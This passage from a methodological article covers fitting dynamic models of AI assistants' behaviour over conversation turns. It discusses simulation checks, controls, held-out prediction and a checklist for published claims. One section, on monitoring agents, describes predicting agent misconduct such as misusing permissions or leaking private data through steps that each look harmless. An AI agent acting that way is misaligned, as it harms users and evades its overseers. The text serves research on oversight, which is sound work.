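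After an alarm, the developer can fork the run and give the same probes to the fork and to a fresh conversation, then repeat them ten turns later. If the gap between their scores closes, a passing deviation probably caused the alarm. If the gap stays the same, the level has probably shifted, and if it keeps growing, a trend is more likely. If the fresh conversation also scores below its old baseline, the cause is probably outside the run, such as a new model version. Xie suggests responses ranging from recalibration and human review to suspending a feature, and adds that a confirmed change may mean discarding earlier calibration guarantees and building new ones.

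## Testing the fitted model against known answers and simpler rules

A dynamic model can misdescribe the assistant even if it converges and passes every identification check. Before relying on its estimates, the developer can test the whole procedure on cases with known answers, then check whether the model predicts new conversations better than a much simpler rule.

### Simulated conversations

The easiest check is parameter recovery. The developer chooses true parameter values, simulates scores from them, fits the model to those scores and compares the estimates with the true values. The simulation should copy the real study, with 40 conversations of 40 turns and the same probe schedule, gaps and rating scale.

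The simulations need to cover several true values of inertia, because a procedure that gives its prior too much weight might return about 0.5 whatever the data, and would appear accurate if the true value happened to be 0.5. The developer could use true values of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, with 200 simulated data sets for each. About 95% of the 95% credible intervals should contain the true value. With 200 data sets per value, that share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a result of 90% would indicate a real problem.

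The simulations with zero inertia show how often the procedure finds an effect that isn't there. The regressions that Dongre and colleagues took as evidence of a restoring force would have failed this check, because independent draws give almost the same slopes.

Simulations that follow the model's assumptions can't test those assumptions, so the developer should also simulate data that violates some of them. For example, a simulated user could stay sarcastic for ten turns while the recorded input doesn't include the sarcasm and the assistant has no carryover. If fitting the model to this data gives an inertia of 0.3, an estimate of 0.4 from real conversations is weak evidence of carryover.

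### An agent with built-in momentum

Simulated scores bypass the language model and the judges. Testing those as well requires a positive control, which is a case where a working method must find an effect because someone put it there. The agent in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* is a candidate. Its designer, Subaharan, gave a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters an external emotional state. After each turn, a program scores the sentiment of the exchange from a word list, the software updates the state, and the next prompt tells the model its current values. For valence (how pleasant the emotion is), the update is

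u(t+1) = m·u(t) + (1 − m)(s(t) − a(t))

a(t+1) = a(t) + u(t+1)

Here a(t) is the state, s(t) is the sentiment score, and u(t) is the latest change in the state. The momentum coefficient, m, is μ in the paper. At m = 0.8, each update repeats 80% of the last change and also moves the state 20% of the way towards the current sentiment score.

Subaharan ran the same 25-turn philosophical conversation five times in each of four conditions. The user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. A run counted as recovered if valence rose above zero after its lowest point. Hysteresis is the area between the falling and rising parts of the valence curve.

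| Condition | Runs that recovered | Turn of recovery | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored state | 0 of 5 | None | 0 |
| m = 0 | 5 of 5 | 14 | 4.36 |
| m = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 14 | 6.85 |
| m = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | None | 21.19 |

Without a stored state, valence stayed near zero throughout, so there was little to recover from.

This momentum differs from the inertia in the basic equation. Combining the two lines above gives

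a(t+1) = 2m·a(t) − m·a(t−1) + (1 − m)s(t)

The state depends on its last two values, and the older value has a negative weight. A deviation therefore swings past neutral and back instead of fading smoothly. At m = 0.8, a full swing takes about 13.5 turns, and the swings halve in size every six turns. At m = 0.95, a full swing takes about 28 turns, which is longer than the conversation and helps explain why no run recovered.

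A first-order model would get this agent badly wrong. If the sentiment scores were independent, the state at m = 0.8 would have these autocorrelations:

| Turns apart | Agent's state | First-order model with φ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 5 | −0.30 | 0.56 |

The condition with m = 0 has no inertia either. The paper's first-order rule is a(t+1) = (1 − α)a(t) + αs(t), so φ is 1 − α. Subaharan set α to 1, so φ is 0 and the state is the previous turn's sentiment. The condition's hysteresis of 4.36 must therefore come from the course of the conversation and the state's effect on the replies, which makes hysteresis a poor measure of inertia.

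Subaharan concludes that outside events determine when the agent recovers. But at m = 0.8, one message can add at most 0.2 to valence. For the agent to recover on the same turn that the user became conciliatory, valence must already have been rising or just below zero.

The paper gives numbers only for the external state, which follows from the equations, and describes differences in the tone of the replies only qualitatively. To make the agent a proper positive control, the developer could set α to 1, 0.6 and 0.2, for inertias of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and have judges rate the replies. The developer should also replace the sentiment scores with a random series, so that the replies can't influence the state, and delete earlier turns from the context, so that the state is the agent's only memory. The fitted model should then estimate inertias of roughly 0, 0.4 and 0.8. If the estimates rise when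 the earlier turns are restored, the conversation itself is adding persistence.

A negative control is even simpler. The developer collects 40 replies from 40 fresh chats, with the user messages in random order, and analyses them as if they were one conversation. The estimates of inertia and drift should both be near zero.

### Predicting new conversations

To test the model on real data, the developer can fit it to 30 conversations and predict each turn's score in the other ten from the turns before it. Holding out scattered turns from every conversation would make the test too easy, because the model could use the scores on both sides of each gap.

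The model has to predict scores better than the usual level, the last score or a regression on the current input does. If scores contain no measurement error, the previous deviation from the usual level explains φ² of the variance in the next one, or 9% at φ = 0.3. For an assistant whose candour has a standard deviation of 8 points, using that deviation reduces the typical prediction error from 8 points to 7.6. The same deviation explains less than 1% of the variance two turns ahead.

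The table compares three rules with predicting the usual level every time. A negative number means that the rule does worse than that.

| Inertia, φ | Reliability of a score | Repeat the last score | Autoregression on scores | State-space model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | −40% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 60% | 64% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −70% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −20% | 16% | 20% |

With 1,600 perfectly measured turns, an inertia of 0.3 would be more than ten standard errors above zero but still almost useless for prediction.

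A rule that predicts from the current input alone is often the hardest simple rule to beat. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, the latest user message alone explained about 65% of the variance in the model's position on the assistant axis. That result is compatible with inertias of 0, 0.3 and 0.5. If the previous position were added as a predictor, the explained share on held-out conversations would stay at 65% with an inertia of 0, but would rise to about 71% at 0.3 and 81% at 0.5.

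### The objection from research on well-being

Psychologists have run a similar test on dynamic measures, with discouraging results. In *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information*, Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues (2019) combined 15 diary and experience-sampling studies with 1,777 people, some healthy and some with a clinical diagnosis. They calculated 16 measures from each person's ratings, including the average, standard deviation and inertia of positive and negative feelings, and used these measures to estimate the well-being of people they had left out of the fit.

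| Outcome | Variance explained by averages | By averages and standard deviations | By the best selection from all 16 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Life satisfaction | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Borderline symptoms | 21% | 28% | 27% |

Variability helped predict borderline symptoms, but no more complex measure improved the prediction of any of the three outcomes. Inertia explained at most 3% of the variance in well-being when used alone. Averages and standard deviations explained no more than 8% of the differences in inertia between people, so inertia carried separate information, but that information had little to do with these outcomes.

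Noise in the estimates of inertia can't fully explain this. Even if the estimates had a reliability of only 0.5, error-free estimates would explain at most 6%, still much less than the averages do.

Later findings are mostly consistent with this. *Do complex affect dynamics improve predictions of psychological and behavioral outcomes?* followed 314 adults for 28 days and tested 117 outcomes. No complex measure of affect dynamics raised the cross-validated R² by more than 5.3 percentage points beyond the average and standard deviation. Wendt, Wright and colleagues (2020) found that only a few complex measures had any additional association with the Big Five traits.

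Critics replied in 2020 that diary prompts arrive at arbitrary moments, whereas the informative part of an emotion may be the recovery from a particular event. For example, the hormone cortisol takes longer to return to normal after a stressful laboratory task in people with depression, even when its level beforehand is similar. The thesis *Determinants of emotion dynamics in daily life* supports this argument. Inertia over hours of daily life and inertia over minutes in the laboratory were both associated with depressive symptoms, but only the laboratory association remained after controlling for the average and variability of negative feelings.

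Other counter-evidence is weaker. *Negative affect instability predicts elevated depressive and generalized anxiety disorder symptoms* controls for the intensity of negative feelings. But instability, the average squared change between successive ratings, depends heavily on variability. In the data of Dejonckheere and colleagues, averages and standard deviations explained at least 78% of instability. *Beyond Mean Affect* (Pracar, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a regression that kept both average and dynamic measures as predictors, but the study had only 34 participants.

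In the 2019 study, "prediction" means estimating well-being for people left out of the fit, not forecasting the future. Many of the questionnaires asked about the past week or two, which favours an average over a measure of change. The critics' argument gives AI developers a reason to measure recovery after a deliberate shock, such as a scripted hostile message, as well as inertia in ordinary conversation.

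### Predicting later misconduct

The matching test for AI is whether dynamics early in a run predict later misconduct, such as misusing a permission. The developer would estimate an agent's usual caution, variability, inertia and reactivity from the first half of each run. They would then forecast misconduct in the second half of held-out runs, first from usual caution alone, then with variability added, and finally with inertia and reactivity as well. A program should detect the misconduct from logs, so that one judge's quirks can't affect both the predictors and the outcome.

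A single ending is weak evidence of how risky a run was. The developer can instead fork each run halfway and finish it 50 times. If ten of the copies misuse the permission, the estimated risk for that run is 20%.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) explains that differences between tasks can make a useless predictor look good. Suppose agents fail 80% of runs on one task and 20% on another, with equal numbers of runs. A predictor that uses only the task's identity has an AUROC of 0.80. This means that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful run 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.50, which is chance. The developer should therefore compare runs of the same task, just as psychologists control for the average.

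Attempts to predict ordinary task failure early in a run have had mixed success. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), no measure of an agent's uncertainty had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run. Confidence became informative only near the end, when it rose 15 percentage points above its average over the first 70% of the run in correct runs and fell 6 points below it in incorrect ones. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) had more success with internal activations, which predicted failure before behavioural features became comparably informative. This is another reason to include an activation measure among the indicators.

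Misconduct may be harder to predict. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict from the opening part of an agent's run, before any openly unethical act, whether the run will end in one. The models do poorly at early stages. Each early step in these runs looks harmless by itself but prepares the unethical act, so a caution score for each step would probably miss the danger too.

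*SafetyDrift* (2026) predicts violations with an absorbing Markov chain, which has at least one state that the process can never leave. If an agent that has read private data has a 10% chance of leaking it at each step, the chance of a leak within five steps is 41%. The paper uses "safety drift" to mean an escalating sequence of actions, which can occur while the agent's usual level of caution stays the same.

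### Happiness ratings across four OpenAI models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, compared a dynamic parameter between AI models and with people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each completed 30 sessions of a gambling task that 747 people had also done. In each of 90 trials, the player chose between a certain amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three trials, the player rated their happiness from 0 to 100. The fitted equation is

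H(t) = β₀ + Σ γ^(t−j) [β_CR·CR(j) + β_EV·EV(j) + β_RPE·RPE(j)]

The sum runs over all trials j up to the current one. CR is the certain amount if the player took it, EV is the expected value of a chosen gamble, and RPE is the gamble's outcome minus its expected value. The forgetting factor γ sets how fast old outcomes lose influence.

The same equation can be written as

H(t) − β₀ = γ(H(t−1) − β₀) + effects of trial t

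This is the state equation with recorded inputs and no innovations, so γ corresponds to φ. Because the model includes the inputs, a lucky streak doesn't automatically look like persistence.

Wang and colleagues found that γ rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and again to GPT-4o, with no significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had values similar to those of people, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had higher values. They suggest that newer models integrate a longer history of outcomes into their reported mood.

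The fit gives this some support. The average pseudo-R², a measure of variance explained, is 0.65, so outcomes clearly affect the ratings. But it was calculated on the same ratings used to fit the model, and with about 36 ratings per session, five parameters would explain roughly 10% of the variance in pure noise. People also account for 747 of the 867 sessions, so an average over sessions would mostly describe them.

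The only alternative equation also contains γ, so comparing the two can't show whether a forgetting factor is necessary. The alternative fits GPT-4o slightly better. A more useful comparison would be with the running total of points. Expected value plus prediction error equals the gamble's outcome, so if all three weights are equal and γ is 1, the equation reduces to β₀ plus a constant times the points won so far. A model that rated its happiness only by its score would therefore have a γ of 1, and newer models may be better at keeping track of the total.

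A higher γ can also offset a lower β. Under a steady reward, happiness settles at β/(1 − γ) above its baseline, which is 4 points for β = 2 and γ = 0.5, and also for β = 1 and γ = 0.75. Wang and colleagues report that sensitivity to certain rewards fell markedly at GPT-4o, while γ rose. Some of the rise in γ could reflect this trade-off. Parameter recovery would show how much, but the paper reports neither a recovery test nor predictions for held-out sessions.

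The study therefore supports the narrow claim that, under this equation, the happiness ratings of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 depend on a longer run of outcomes than those of GPT-3.5. The evidence for a trend across generations comes from only four models by one developer, the newest from April 2025.

### A checklist for published claims

| Claim | Question to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Does each score cover its own turns? | Running totals and overlapping windows create correlation by themselves |
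| Any | Is there evidence that the judges treat early and late replies alike? | Longer replies or a new style can shift the ratings |
| Any | How many separate trajectories and models are there? | Extra turns or repeated sessions don't add models |
| Any | Does the procedure recover known values from simulated data of the same size? | Short, noisy series can give biased estimates |
| Any | Does the model beat the average, the last score and the current input on new conversations? | A close fit to old data may be overfitting |
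| Drift | Is there a control of matching length, with the same probes? | A long context or a change of topic can lower the scores |
| Drift | Did the researchers check whether the change lasted? | A single shock can depress the scores for many turns |
| Inertia | Did the model's own replies stay in the context? | Replaying a fixed transcript removes the effect of the model's own replies |
| Inertia | Did the researchers fix or record the inputs, and separate noise from change in the state? | Similar inputs raise the estimate, and noise lowers it |
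| Inertia | Is the unit a token, a tool call or a turn? | Values in different units can't be compared directly |
| Stability | How large a change could the study have missed? | With a standard error of 1.8 points, a fall of 3 points could easily go unnoticed |
| Stability | Did the situation call for a change? | An agent that ignores new instructions also has steady scores |
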